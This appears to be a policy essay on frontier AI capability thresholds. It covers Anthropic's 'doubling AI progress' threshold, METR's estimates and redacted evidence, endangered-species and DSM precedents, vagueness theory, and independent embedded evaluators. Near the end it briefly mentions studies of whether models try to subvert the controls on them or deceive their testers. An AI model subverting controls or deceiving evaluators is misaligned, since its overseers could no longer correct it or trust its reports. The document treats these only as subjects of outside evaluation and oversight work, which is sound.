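| METR's calculation from the private August report | 1.97 | 76 times |
| The policy's threshold | 2 | 81 times |
| METR, highest of its alternative analyses | 2.9 | 585 times |

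The 95 per cent interval for the main analysis runs from 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa notes that it reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the results from the public models alone could be explained by a single jump at the first Mythos model, with no lasting change in the trend. Adding recent unreleased models made that explanation less likely and raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

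These figures mostly cover tasks with clear answers, but the threshold concerns AI capabilities as a whole. The true figure could be lower if models are improving more slowly at choosing research questions.

Cotra estimates how much AI must be helping researchers in a different way. Doubling overall progress requires work on algorithms to go perhaps two to three times as fast. But researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and AI that saves them time does not supply more chips. In a simple economic model, the pace of work on algorithms is proportional to $W^{\alpha}K^{1-\alpha}$, where $W$ is research labour, $K$ is computing power for experiments, and $\alpha$ is the importance of labour. If labour and computing power matter equally, $\alpha$ is 0.5, and tripling the pace with the same chips requires $3^{2} = 9$ times as much labour.

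Cotra adds that faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, and estimates a figure of about ten, with great uncertainty. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated their own speed-up at about 12 times, which Cotra finds surprisingly close. But the calculation depends heavily on $\alpha$. Tripling the pace takes about 5 times as much labour if $\alpha$ is 0.7, and about 39 times if it is 0.3. The poll result therefore only weakly supports a doubling, and METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

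The dispute over the size of the speed-up would not matter if the threshold marked a sharp kind with a wide gap around it. Suppose research operations below the boundary improved their models at no more than three times the old pace, and those above it at ten times or more. All the estimates in the table would then fall on the same side, and METR and Anthropic could have reached the same verdict without agreeing on a number.

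In passages that Mowshowitz quotes from the August report, Anthropic calls the doubling threshold a "potential early warning" rather than a boundary of that sort. Its main concern is that AI progress could compound until a single year brings an improvement of between a thousand and ten billion times. With the ninefold baseline, a thousandfold improvement is 3.1 years of ordinary progress in one year. METR would not have been surprised if Anthropic's current pace were three times the old one, so the early warning may leave less time than the name implies.

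### Twice as fast as what

The 1.9 and the 1.4 in the table come from different comparisons. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two possible explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been understated, which would exaggerate its later gains, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. A slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also make the increase look larger than it is.

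An earlier version of the threshold, from 2024, used a third baseline. It compared progress in the world's most capable model with the average rate from early 2018 to early 2024, according to the forum post *anthropic announcing our updated responsible scaling policy*. Anthropic could therefore have crossed one version of the threshold without crossing the other, even if everyone agreed on every score.

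The current policy requires progress to be twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has observed without such help over at least three generations of models. Cotra's argument mainly concerns the comparison with past progress, but the comparison with expected progress could give a different answer.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI. If progress is twice as fast as before, other causes would account for 20 per cent of the increase, and progress without AI would be 1.2 times its old rate. AI's speed-up relative to that rate is $2 / 1.2 = 1.67$. For this ratio to reach two, total progress would have to be about 2.7 times its old rate.

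On this reading, Anthropic was below the threshold in October by METR's central figures, though METR considers a pace of 2.7 possible. The 80 per cent is also a subjective estimate, and if AI caused all of the acceleration, the ratio would be two after all. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much AI had contributed.

The cause of the late-2025 speed-up also affects whether it could raise the standard for later progress. Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI caused it, so if it lasted for three generations of models, it could count as the fastest progress without AI. METR also thought that other factors probably played a large part at that time.

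A wide gap would make the choice of baseline much less important. If progress were ten times as fast as one baseline, it would still be 7.5 times as fast as a baseline a third higher. The growth model described earlier needs no historical baseline, because it defines the boundary by whether better software raises the growth rate. Researchers would still need past data to tell which side a company was on, but they wouldn't have to choose which past period counted as normal.

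### One model or the whole company

The statements of 9 and 10 November don't contradict each other, because Anthropic assessed Mythos 5.2 in the system card and its own expected rate of progress in the filing. METR (2026), using observations from September, also thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research. That finding bears on whether AI could replace Anthropic's researchers, but a company's progress can double even if all its models still need human researchers to work with them.

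Anthropic's policy combines the two conditions in a single threshold. It calls a model that crosses this threshold "highly capable", a status that can trigger the outside review of risk reports described earlier. But the pace of progress is a property of a company's research operation, and several models may contribute to it. If Anthropic has met the threshold because of models it expects to build, it is unclear whether any existing model is "highly capable", and so whether the company's next report requires the review. In the filing, Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications.

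If the threshold marked a real kind, researchers could find out what its members were. Judging by the growth model, they would probably be research operations, so it would be a mistake to ask whether Mythos 5.2 alone had doubled the pace. Discovering the boundary would not settle which models need safeguards once an operation has crossed it. The policy would still have to specify that, and a company might reasonably choose all the models that work on its research.

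### Observed or expected

Anthropic's threshold is met when the company "observe[s] or expect[s]" a doubling. Its public argument in August was about acceleration that had already begun, but in November it relied on what it expected to happen. The policy could therefore require a different verdict even without a new model or a change in old scores. Anthropic did not add this option in November, since the 2024 version also allowed for projections.

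Allowing it is reasonable because benchmarks measure finished models, which rest on research done months earlier. In its filing, Anthropic described much of its evidence as "derived from lagging indicators". A company that waited until it could establish a doubling from benchmark scores could be well past the threshold before it acted.

But the policy does not specify how soon the doubling must happen or how likely it must be. A company could satisfy the wording whether it expected its progress to double in three months or in three years. According to Zinner, Anthropic did not say in the filing which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. Without a date, outsiders can't later check whether the forecast was right.

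Even if the boundary were sharp, forecasters would still disagree about when it would be crossed. But a sharp boundary would strengthen the case for acting on a forecast, because a company might have very little time between the first observed change and a much faster pace.

### Evidence that outsiders cannot see

METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The redactions covered forecasts for future models, the evidence most relevant to the November decision. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for carrying out the company's policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

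METR's access was also limited. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and METR did not ask for or receive access to try the unreleased models. It worked from internal records and interviews, so it depended on Anthropic for the raw data.

Full publication would have let outsiders examine the forecasts and the share of acceleration attributed to AI, but it would not have ended the dispute. Outsiders would still have had to choose a baseline and decide how soon an expected doubling must come. METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

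Outsiders wouldn't see this evidence even if the boundary were sharp. They might eventually notice that a company had crossed it, because the improvement between its released models would become very large. But a company can use a model internally for months without releasing it, so outsiders would learn of the crossing late unless the company told them.

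## Species lists and psychiatric diagnosis as precedents

Conservation officials and psychiatrists also have to act on categories whose boundaries experts dispute. When the US government lists a species as endangered, it can restrict what people do on their own land, and a diagnosis of major depression can determine whether an insurer pays for treatment. People in both fields have made such decisions for decades without agreeing on what a species or a mental disorder is.

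### What the Endangered Species Act protects

Congress passed the Endangered Species Act in 1973 without choosing among biologists' definitions of a species. The Act's current wording also counts as a "species" any subspecies, and any "distinct population segment" of a vertebrate species that interbreeds when mature. The government can therefore protect a group of animals while biologists still disagree about its rank. It can also protect a species in the places where it is in trouble without protecting it everywhere. In the 1990s, according to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service, bald eagles were healthy in Alaska but threatened in the 48 contiguous states.

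Biologists seldom use the phrase "distinct population segment", so the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service and the National Marine Fisheries Service, which administer the Act, had to define it. Their *Policy Regarding the Recognition of Distinct Vertebrate Population Segments* (1996) sets two tests. A population must be discrete, meaning either that it differs markedly from the rest of its species in body, behaviour or ecology, or that an international border separates it from the rest and the two countries manage the animals differently. It must also be significant to its species, for example because it lives in an unusual setting or its loss would leave a large gap in the species' range. If it passes both tests, officials ask whether it is endangered or threatened.

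Several commenters on the draft objected to words such as "markedly" and "significant". The agencies kept the words in their ordinary senses and promised to explain in full why each population passed or failed. A committee of the National Research Council saw no sound scientific reason to use national borders. The agencies agreed that using them was sometimes a matter of policy, but thought it reasonable for a national law. They refused to use state borders, although this would have let them reward states that managed a species well by lifting its protection there. They reasoned that a state border couldn't justify removing a population from the list if it couldn't justify adding one.

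Congress had told the agencies to use this power "sparingly", and by 1996 only about 30 of more than 300 listed native vertebrates were population segments. The definition doesn't allow the agencies to list a population of plants or insects, a restriction they recognised as inconsistent but could not change. In *Testimony of Steven P. Quarles*, the lawyer Steven Quarles complained to the Senate that the Act defines its crucial term "in an unusual way" and that listing any such unit has adverse consequences. There is also no accepted way to rank the listed units by importance, according to *The Taxonomic Basis of Subspecies Listed as Threatened and Endangered*, a critical review.

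### The red wolf

Red wolves once lived across much of the eastern United States. Habitat loss and campaigns to eradicate predators reduced them to a few small populations, and coyotes spread east and bred with the survivors. The Fish and Wildlife Service captured the last wolves it could find in Texas and Louisiana, and by 1980 the species was officially extinct in the wild. All living red wolves descend from 12 of the captured animals, according to *The paradoxical extinction* (vonHoldt, Macaire and Brzeski, 2026). The government began releasing descendants of those 12 in North Carolina in 1987.

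In 1991 the geneticists Robert Wayne and Susan Jenks proposed that the red wolf was a hybrid of gray wolves and coyotes. They relied on mitochondrial DNA, a small part of the genome that animals usually inherit from their mothers. Experts on anatomy answered that fossils and old skulls did not fit this theory, as *Considering Pleistocene North American wolves and coyotes* recounts. The dispute had legal consequences because a recent cross between two common animals is not clearly a species, a subspecies or a population segment.

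Anyone can petition the Service to remove a species from the list. The Service must decide, within 90 days if practicable, whether the petition contains substantial information that removal may be warranted. It rejected one petition about the red wolf in 1992 and received another, from the National Wilderness Institute, in August 1995. The Service took two years to decide on the second petition, a period that included a moratorium on new listings and severe funding cuts.

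In its *90-Day Finding for a Petition To Delist the Red Wolf* (1997), the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service accepted that wolves and coyotes had interbred extensively in the Southeast. But it found no conclusive evidence that the red wolf had originated as a hybrid, and it gave DNA no more weight than anatomy, behaviour, ecology or fossils. Requiring conclusive evidence seems stricter than asking whether removal may be warranted, and in practice it put the burden of proof on whoever wanted to change the list.

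In 2018 Congress ordered an independent assessment, and the Service asked the National Academies, a private institution that advises the government on science, to carry it out. Its report, *Evaluating the Taxonomic Status of the Mexican Gray Wolf* (2019), also covers the red wolf and divides the dispute into three questions. Were the historical red wolves a distinct lineage? Are today's red wolves distinct from gray wolves and coyotes? Do today's red wolves descend from the historical ones?

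On the first question, the committee had fossils from Florida about 10,000 years old, and skull measurements that separated red wolves from gray wolves. Researchers disagreed over whether the skulls showed a separate species or only a subspecies. The evidence on the second question was better. Red wolves in North Carolina look different from the coyotes around them, behave socially more like gray wolves, and tend to choose other red wolves as mates when they can. They also have some genetic ancestry not found in the gray wolves and western coyotes used for comparison. The third question was the hardest, because nobody had yet sequenced the genomes of old specimens. The evidence was compatible with descent from the historical wolves but couldn't establish it.

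The committee considered four possible classifications of the red wolf. It rejected the idea that red wolves are a recent mixture, because most of the interbreeding seemed to predate the coyotes' spread and some of the red wolf's DNA had diverged long before. It rejected a subspecies of coyote because the animals differ too much in body and behaviour, and a subspecies of gray wolf because red wolves are genetically closer to coyotes. The remaining option was a distinct species, possibly with some mixed ancestry. The committee added that DNA from historical specimens could change this assessment.

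Because the Act defines "species" broadly, the government could have listed the red wolf as a species or as a subspecies of either relative. Biologists could disagree about which of these three classifications was right without affecting the listing. Only a finding that the red wolf was a recent mixture would clearly have put its protection in doubt.

The report was only advice, but it supported the Service's position, and the red wolf stayed on the list. Listing did not secure its survival. Shootings and policy changes cut the wild population from at least 130 in 2011 to as few as seven, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Four Litters of Wild Red Wolf Pups Born in North Carolina* (2026). ABC11's *Endangered Red Wolves rebound in NC with four new litters* (2026) puts it at 22 adults. A listing can also come to protect a species less without any change to the list. In July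 2026 the Trump administration narrowed the definition of "harm" under the Act, according to the Associated Press' *Trump administration rolls back a key protection for imperiled wildlife* (2026).

Some of the genetic variation that conservationists want to save is also found in animals outside the category. vonHoldt, Hinton and colleagues (2022), in *Reviving ghost alleles*, found that 38 to 62 per cent of coyote genomes in southwestern Louisiana contained red wolf ancestry. Some of these coyotes probably carry genetic variants that the captive wolves have lost, and vonHoldt, Macaire and Brzeski suggest using them in breeding. The dispute became more complicated in 2025, when a biotechnology company said it had cloned red wolves (Fitzgerald 2026, *Colossal Biosciences Said It Cloned Red Wolves. Is It for Real?*).

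### Names and specimens

The red wolf has had a valid scientific name since 1851, according to *Red Wolf (Canis rufus) Recovery*, although biologists have since revised which animals the name covers. Taxonomists keep names stable by tying each one to a type specimen, usually a single preserved animal or plant in a museum.

The type specimen determines which group gets the name, but not how far the group extends. If taxonomists split a species in two, the part that includes the type keeps the old name and the other part gets a different one. If they merge two species, the older name normally wins. The type doesn't have to be typical of its species. It can be unusually small or badly preserved, as long as taxonomists can tell which group it belongs to.

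Taxonomists sometimes misidentify specimens. Linnaeus named the Asian elephant in 1758, and the specimens he relied on included an elephant foetus in a jar. More than 250 years later, researchers analysed its proteins and DNA and found that it was an African elephant. The naming rules allowed them to choose another of Linnaeus's original specimens as the sole type, and they picked a skeleton in Florence. The Asian elephant kept its name without anyone having to settle the exact limits of the species.

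### Who should keep the list

Type specimens keep names stable, but they don't determine how many species there are. In 2011 Colin Groves and Peter Grubb raised the number of recognised species of cattle, antelopes and their relatives from 143 to 279, mostly by applying a version of the phylogenetic definition to animals that biologists already knew. Such a change can turn one common species into several rare ones, each with its own claim on conservation money.

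Stephen Garnett and Les Christidis called this anarchy. In a passage quoted by Knight (2017) in *Taxonomical Anarchy Hampers Conservation*, they wrote that the assumption that species are fixed entities underlies every international agreement on biodiversity, yet taxonomists are free to redefine species. The news report *Professors call for an end to the chaotic classification of organisms* (2017) describes their proposed remedy. The International Union of Biological Sciences would take charge, a commission would write the rules, and subcommittees would apply them to different groups of organisms. A judicial committee would make the final decision in disputes.

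Many taxonomists objected. *Taxonomy is not beholden to its dependencies* (2017) rejects the premise that taxonomy is a service that needs governing, and defends it as an independent science. Scott Thomson and many colleagues replied more fully in 2018, in *Taxonomy Based on Science is Necessary for Global Conservation*. They opposed letting subcommittees check taxonomic papers for compliance, and argued that the existing system has accommodated new knowledge for centuries. If a committee could block a classification because it was inconvenient for conservation, the list would no longer be reliable evidence of what exists.

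Garnett and Christidis also had a point, because a customs officer can't enforce a trade ban using several conflicting lists. The two sides moved closer in 2020, when Garnett, Christidis and a group that included Thomson published ten principles for a single authoritative list of the world's species. Under these principles, the list must rest on science alone, and its managers must not restrict what taxonomists may publish. The managers decide which proposals to adopt and give their reasons. Criteria can differ between groups of organisms, and every old version remains available, so a law or a study can refer to the list as it stood on a certain date.

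This gives users a stable list without requiring taxonomists to agree. But somebody still has to choose between 143 species and 279, and an authoritative list makes that choice more influential.

### Diagnosis by counting symptoms

Psychiatrists have no type specimen for depression. They have a written rule instead, in the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM), which the American Psychiatric Association publishes. The rule for major depression lists nine symptoms:

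- depressed mood
- loss of interest or pleasure
- a change in weight or appetite
- sleeping too little or too much
- agitation or slowed movement
- fatigue
- feelings of worthlessness or guilt
- poor concentration
- thoughts of death or suicide

A patient must have at least five of these symptoms in the same two weeks, including at least one of the first two. The symptoms must cause distress or impair the patient's life, and the clinician has to rule out certain other causes, such as drugs.

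A diagnosis of major depression requires at least five of nine symptoms, including depressed mood or loss of interest. There are 256 ways to have five or more of the nine, and 227 of them qualify because the other 29 include neither of those two symptoms. Two patients with five symptoms each may share only one, the minimum possible on a list of nine. One patient might have depressed mood, weight loss, insomnia, agitation and fatigue, while another has loss of interest, fatigue, guilt, poor concentration and thoughts of death. They share only fatigue. If the shared symptom were disturbed sleep, one patient could be sleeping four hours a night and the other twelve.

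Such variety is common in practice. In 2015 Eiko Fried and Randolph Nesse examined 3,703 depressed outpatients in a large American treatment study. They divided symptoms more finely than the manual does and found 1,030 different symptom profiles. The most common profile fit fewer than 2 per cent of the patients.

The five-symptom threshold has no special basis in biology. Robert Spitzer, who led the 1980 edition, later explained that four had seemed too few and six too many. The World Health Organization's current classification adds hopelessness to the list and requires five symptoms out of ten, so some patients meet the criteria for depression under one system but not the other.

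### How often clinicians agree

Before 1980 the manual gave short descriptions of each disorder, and psychiatrists often disagreed about the same patient. Spitzer's team wrote explicit criteria largely to fix this. Researchers measure the result with a statistic called kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is how often two clinicians agree and $p_e$ is how often they would agree by chance. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. Suppose two clinicians see the same patients and each diagnoses depression in 30 per cent of them. They would agree on 58 per cent of patients by chance ($0.3^2 + 0.7^2$), so raw agreement of 70 per cent gives a kappa of only about 0.29.

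The field trials for the fifth edition, DSM-5, tested this at clinics in the United States and Canada. Two clinicians interviewed each patient between a few hours and two weeks apart, without knowing each other's diagnosis. Darrel Regier and colleagues published the results in 2013. The last column below is a calculation that assumes each clinician diagnoses 30 per cent of patients with the disorder.

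| Diagnosis | Kappa | If one clinician makes the diagnosis, chance that the other does too |
|---|---|---|
| Major neurocognitive disorder, such as dementia | 0.78 | 85% |
| Post-traumatic stress disorder | 0.67 | 77% |
| Schizophrenia | 0.46 | 62% |
| Major depression | 0.28 | 50% |
| Generalised anxiety disorder | 0.20 | 44% |

The organisers had said beforehand that they would accept a kappa between 0.2 and 0.4, which critics thought too lenient. A proposed diagnosis of mixed anxiety and depression had a kappa of about zero, and the final manual left it out of the main list.

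The criteria for depression had hardly changed since the previous edition, so new wording can't explain its low score. Clinicians in the trials interviewed patients in their usual way, and studies usually find much better agreement when clinicians read out set questions. So to agree, clinicians needed to gather evidence in the same way as well as follow the same written rule.

When a diagnosis requires a minimum number of symptoms, clinicians disagree more about patients near the cutoff. Suppose a clinician notices each real symptom 90 per cent of the time and never records a false one. A patient with exactly five symptoms gets the diagnosis only if the clinician notices all five, which happens 59 per cent of the time. Two clinicians would then agree about this patient in 52 per cent of cases, barely more often than if each had tossed a coin. For a patient with all nine symptoms, they would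 agree in about 98 per cent of cases.

### Clusters or dimensions

In *Diseases as Homeostatic Property Clusters*, de Canson argues that if diseases are natural kinds, they are property clusters of Boyd's sort, each held together by a mechanism. In multiple sclerosis, immune cells damage the insulation around nerve fibres. This explains the loss of vision, the lesions on brain scans, the benefit of drugs that dampen the immune system, and the gradual worsening. A disease can be such a kind even if nobody yet knows its mechanism, so depression could still be one even though we don't know what causes it.

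Depression could also be a cluster without a single underlying mechanism. In a passage that de Canson quotes, Boyd allows that the properties of a kind may simply favour one another, and Borsboom has proposed something similar for mental disorders. For example, insomnia causes fatigue, fatigue makes it hard to concentrate, and failing at work leads to guilt and more insomnia. If symptoms cause one another in this way, there may be no underlying disease, but the symptoms would still tend to occur together, and treating one could relieve the others.

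The weak point is the boundary between clusters, since depression and anxiety overlap a great deal. De Canson answers that even if the two aren't separate kinds, real psychiatric diseases may exist that don't match the current definitions. De Canson also warns against treating people as healthy because their diagnosis doesn't match a natural kind, since they may well have a disease that the manual describes badly.

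Supporters of dimensions think many of these boundaries don't exist. They would describe a patient's level of distress, fearfulness or disordered thinking, as doctors describe blood pressure. Their best evidence comes from statistical tests designed to tell latent classes from latent traits. Nick Haslam and colleagues reviewed 317 such findings in 2020, and those favouring dimensions outnumbered those favouring categories by about five to one. Dimensions also keep information that a yes-or-no diagnosis loses. A patient with four severe symptoms may be worse off than one with five mild ones, but only the second can qualify for a diagnosis of major depression.

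A clinician who uses dimensions still has to decide whom to treat. One common questionnaire scores each of the nine symptoms of depression from 0 to 3, for a total of 0 to 27, and England's public talking-therapy service counts a score of 10 or more as a clinical case. A patient who goes from 10 to 9 no longer counts as a case, but the change may be only measurement error. The service therefore also reports "reliable recovery", which requires patients to finish below the cutoffs and to have improved by more than the questionnaire's measurement error, which for this one means at least six points.

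The World Health Organization has moved furthest from separate categories in classifying personality disorders. Its current classification replaced most of the old types with one disorder graded as mild, moderate or severe. In 2013, the American manual put a partly dimensional scheme for these disorders in a separate section but kept the old categories for official use.

### Revising the manual

The American Psychiatric Association's board of trustees has the final say on changes to the manual. The board can correct serious mistakes, though sometimes slowly. The manual listed homosexuality as a mental disorder from its first edition in 1952 until the trustees removed it in 1973. Opponents forced a referendum the next year, and 58 per cent of the members who voted supported the removal. Since 2017 anyone has been able to propose a change with supporting evidence, and the association can make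 changes without waiting for a new edition.

A revision can also change who has a disorder without any change in the patients. Until 2013, clinicians normally didn't diagnose major depression in someone whose symptoms began after the death of a loved one and had lasted less than two months. DSM-5 dropped this exception, and critics said the change would turn ordinary grief into an illness. The same edition merged Asperger's disorder into autism spectrum disorder, but people with a well-established diagnosis of Asperger's were to receive the new diagnosis so that they wouldn't lose services because the definition had changed.

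Because the manual was authoritative, researchers recruited patients by its categories for decades, which made it harder to discover that the categories might be wrong. In 2013 Thomas Insel, the director of the US National Institute of Mental Health, announced that the institute would move its research away from them. Others questioned the independence of the people who wrote the manual, because 69 per cent of the DSM-5 task force had reported financial ties to the drug industry.

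### Compared with capability thresholds

An AI developer has a more direct conflict of interest than either of these institutions, because it decides whether its own model needs costly safeguards. The Fish and Wildlife Service doesn't profit when it takes wolves off the list. Opponents of a listing can also petition the Service and get a published answer with reasons, a right that outsiders generally don't have under frontier safety policies.

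Both institutions had much more time, however. The red wolf stayed on the list during the two years the Service spent on the 1995 petition, so it remained protected. During a similar delay over a new AI model, the public would remain protected only if the developer kept its safeguards on until the dispute was over.

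## Making thresholds determinate, contestable and revisable

A developer can keep its safeguards on throughout a dispute only if its policy makes clear which models are in dispute. The phrase "significantly help" doesn't make this clear. It clearly excludes a model that adds nothing to what novices can already do and includes one that lets most of them succeed, but competent English speakers hesitate or disagree about the cases in between.

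### The sorites problem

Greek philosophers knew this difficulty as the sorites, from their word for a heap. One grain of sand is not a heap, and adding a single grain never seems to turn something else into a heap, so it appears that no amount of sand is a heap. The same argument works for AI models if we count how many extra novices in a thousand finish a practice project with a model's help:

1. A model that adds no successes does not significantly help.
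2. If a model that adds $n$ successes does not significantly help, neither does one that adds $n + 1$.
3. Therefore a model that adds 900 successes does not significantly help.

The conclusion is absurd, but it follows from the premises by 900 steps of ordinary logic. A developer could reason this way in good faith through a long series of releases, because each release would seem to deserve the same verdict as the one before.

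Epistemicists reject the second premise. They think there is an exact number at which help becomes significant, but that we can't discover it. Timothy Williamson, the best-known defender of this view, argues that people's use of a word fixes its boundary in a way too complicated for anyone to trace. Suppose the boundary is at 112 extra successes. Someone who says that a model "significantly helps" when it adds 113 is right, but only by luck, because a tiny difference in how people use the phrase would have put the boundary at 114.

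An epistemicist developer can treat doubt about the boundary like any other doubt. If it is 30 per cent confident that a model is past the hidden line, it can use that figure to weigh the burden of unnecessary safeguards against the harm from missing ones. But the way English speakers use words would determine where the line falls, and that usage has no particular connection with danger. It is hard to see why a safety team should care which side of the line a model is on.

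Supervaluationists, following Kit Fine, think the meaning of a vague word leaves several exact boundaries open. Each permissible way of making the word exact is a precisification. A statement is true if it is true on every precisification, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither. Suppose any cut-off from 5 to 20 percentage points of uplift would be a reasonable reading of "significantly help". The statement "this model significantly helps" is then false for a model that adds 3 points, true for one that adds 30, and neither true nor false for one that adds 12.

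This also deals with the paradox, because every precisification has a cut-off somewhere. The second premise is therefore false on all of them, even though no single step is where it fails on all of them. Critics find it odd that "there is an exact cut-off" is true when no number is the cut-off. That may be a serious defect in a theory of language, but a policy needs only the sorting into three groups.

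### A three-zone rule

To apply this to real tests, we have to allow for measurement error as well. Let $c_{\text{low}}$ and $c_{\text{high}}$ be the lowest and highest reasonable cut-offs, and let $u_{\text{low}}$ and $u_{\text{high}}$ be the ends of the 95 per cent interval for a model's uplift. Then:

$$\text{clearly below if } u_{\text{high}} < c_{\text{low}}, \qquad \text{clearly above if } u_{\text{low}} > c_{\text{high}}, \qquad \text{otherwise borderline}$$

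The policy also needs a default for borderline models. If leaving out necessary safeguards is much worse than adding unnecessary ones, the default should be to add safeguards.

A rough calculation from the success rates in the laboratory trial of novices gives a 95 per cent interval of about −9 to +6 points for the models' uplift. If reasonable cut-offs range from 5 to 20 points, the rule classes the models of mid-2025 as borderline, not clearly below the threshold, because the interval extends above the lowest cut-off. A small trial produces a wide interval, so a developer can't use one to get a model classed as below the threshold.

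One can object that the rule replaces one arbitrary line with two, since choosing 5 points rather than 4 as the lowest reasonable cut-off also seems arbitrary. Philosophers call this problem higher-order vagueness. It troubles supervaluationists because they want to describe what words already mean, whereas policy writers can stipulate the two numbers.

The middle zone serves a purpose even though borderline models get the same safeguards by default as models clearly above it. A borderline model's developer can get the safeguards lifted by producing better evidence, and the policy can set a date by which someone has to look for it. The published verdict is also more accurate, since "borderline" would have described Anthropic's estimated speed-up of 1.97 better than "less than two". These differences answer a more awkward objection, that the developer might as well have a single threshold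 at the lower cut-off of 5 points.

British nuclear regulators have long used a middle band between acceptable and unacceptable risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reports that a member of the public's yearly risk of death from a plant is "unacceptable" above one in 10,000 and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million. Between those figures, operators must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

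### What to measure

Training compute can be measured exactly but is only loosely related to danger, so other proposals try to set thresholds that track danger more closely without making assessors disagree too much.

Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, cites the UK government's request that companies define thresholds so that "multiple observers with access to the same information would agree" on whether a model had met them. Pistillo thinks existing policies fail this test because their capability levels are loosely worded, some have no defined upper level, and they differ so much between companies that outsiders can't compare them.

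Pistillo would replace these levels with a standard list of precursory capabilities, the smaller skills without which a model could not do something dangerous. Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) calls them "but for" skills and arranges them on a scale from basic abilities to those just short of an unacceptable risk, so that developers and governments get several warnings instead of one. Pistillo wants standards bodies such as ISO to settle the list after the Frontier Model Forum builds an initial consensus among developers.

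Assessors would probably agree more often about a small skill, such as recognising a contaminated culture in a photograph, than about "significant help". But the scheme works as described only if each skill is necessary, and in a property cluster no single property is necessary. A model that can't read photographs might ask the novice what colour the liquid is and whether it has gone cloudy, and reach the same diagnosis. If a policy treated reading photographs as necessary, this model would look safer than it is. The list is still useful if developers treat each skill as an indicator that raises or lowers the estimate, and don't take a missing skill as proof of safety.

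Koessler and colleagues start from the harm. A risk threshold limits how likely a given harm may be. For example, it might allow the chance of cybercriminals using an AI system to cause a certain amount of damage to rise by at most a certain number of percentage points. American aviation rules set a limit of this kind, allowing at most a one-in-a-billion chance per flight-hour of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing.

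Risk thresholds make developers decide how much risk is acceptable before they see a result, which leaves less room for motivated reasoning. They also avoid committing anyone to particular safeguards too early. But estimates of risk from AI are still very unreliable, and developers who must stay under a threshold have a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions. They think regulators have the most legitimacy to decide how much risk is acceptable.

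The formula for expected harm given earlier shows how this could work. Suppose a regulator accepts at most 0.01 extra successful attacks a year from a model, and experts expect between 0.05 and 0.2 attempts a year by people who use it. The largest acceptable uplift is the limit divided by the number of attempts:

$$\frac{0.01}{0.2} = 5 \text{ percentage points}, \qquad \frac{0.01}{0.05} = 20 \text{ percentage points}$$

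This gives the range of cut-offs used above, along with a reason for it. Anyone with better evidence about the number of attempts can argue for changing the range.

### Rules and standards

Lawyers have a similar choice between exact rules and flexible standards. In 1927, Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote for the US Supreme Court that a driver who can't tell whether a train is coming must stop at the crossing and, if necessary, get out and look. Seven years later, Justice Benjamin Cardozo pointed out that getting out could be useless or even dangerous, because a train might arrive while the driver was walking back to the car. The court returned to asking whether the driver had taken reasonable care.

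Holmes's rule was easy to apply but sometimes gave the wrong answer. The standard of "reasonable care" fits more cases, but drivers can't be sure in advance what a court will think. The legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued in 1992 that rules take more work to write than standards but less to apply, so they are worth writing when the same situation comes up very often.

Few models come near a capability threshold in any year, and each differs from the last, so Kaplow's argument supports using standards. But the developer's conflict of interest is a reason to prefer rules. A three-zone rule combines the two. Exact cut-offs decide the clear cases, and someone, preferably from outside the developer, applies a standard to the borderline ones.

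### Who may challenge a verdict

Someone who thinks a verdict is wrong may dispute the measurement, the interpretation of the threshold or the threshold itself. Inside access matters most for disputes about measurement, which usually require the model or the raw results. Disputing the interpretation requires only the policy and the scores, which outsiders can use if the developer publishes them. Evidence that the threshold is in the wrong place may come from outside the company, for example from biology or crime statistics.

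In late 2026 two developers began to grant such access. On 15 October, Anthropic announced employee-like access for a team from METR in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It explained that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it lets evaluators see the evidence and publish reasoned conclusions. It also said that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto what they publish.

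A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a study of whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception.

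| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Employee-like, including internal tools | Selected models, training data and records; approved staff | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts |
| What the company can redact | Certain sensitive findings | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
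| Other limits on publication | No veto | Nothing from staff conversations unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently | No results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| What the assessor can disclose about the limits | Whether Anthropic redacted anything and whether findings depended on it | How redactions or a refusal to confirm affected the conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI refused and whether restrictions affected the conclusions |

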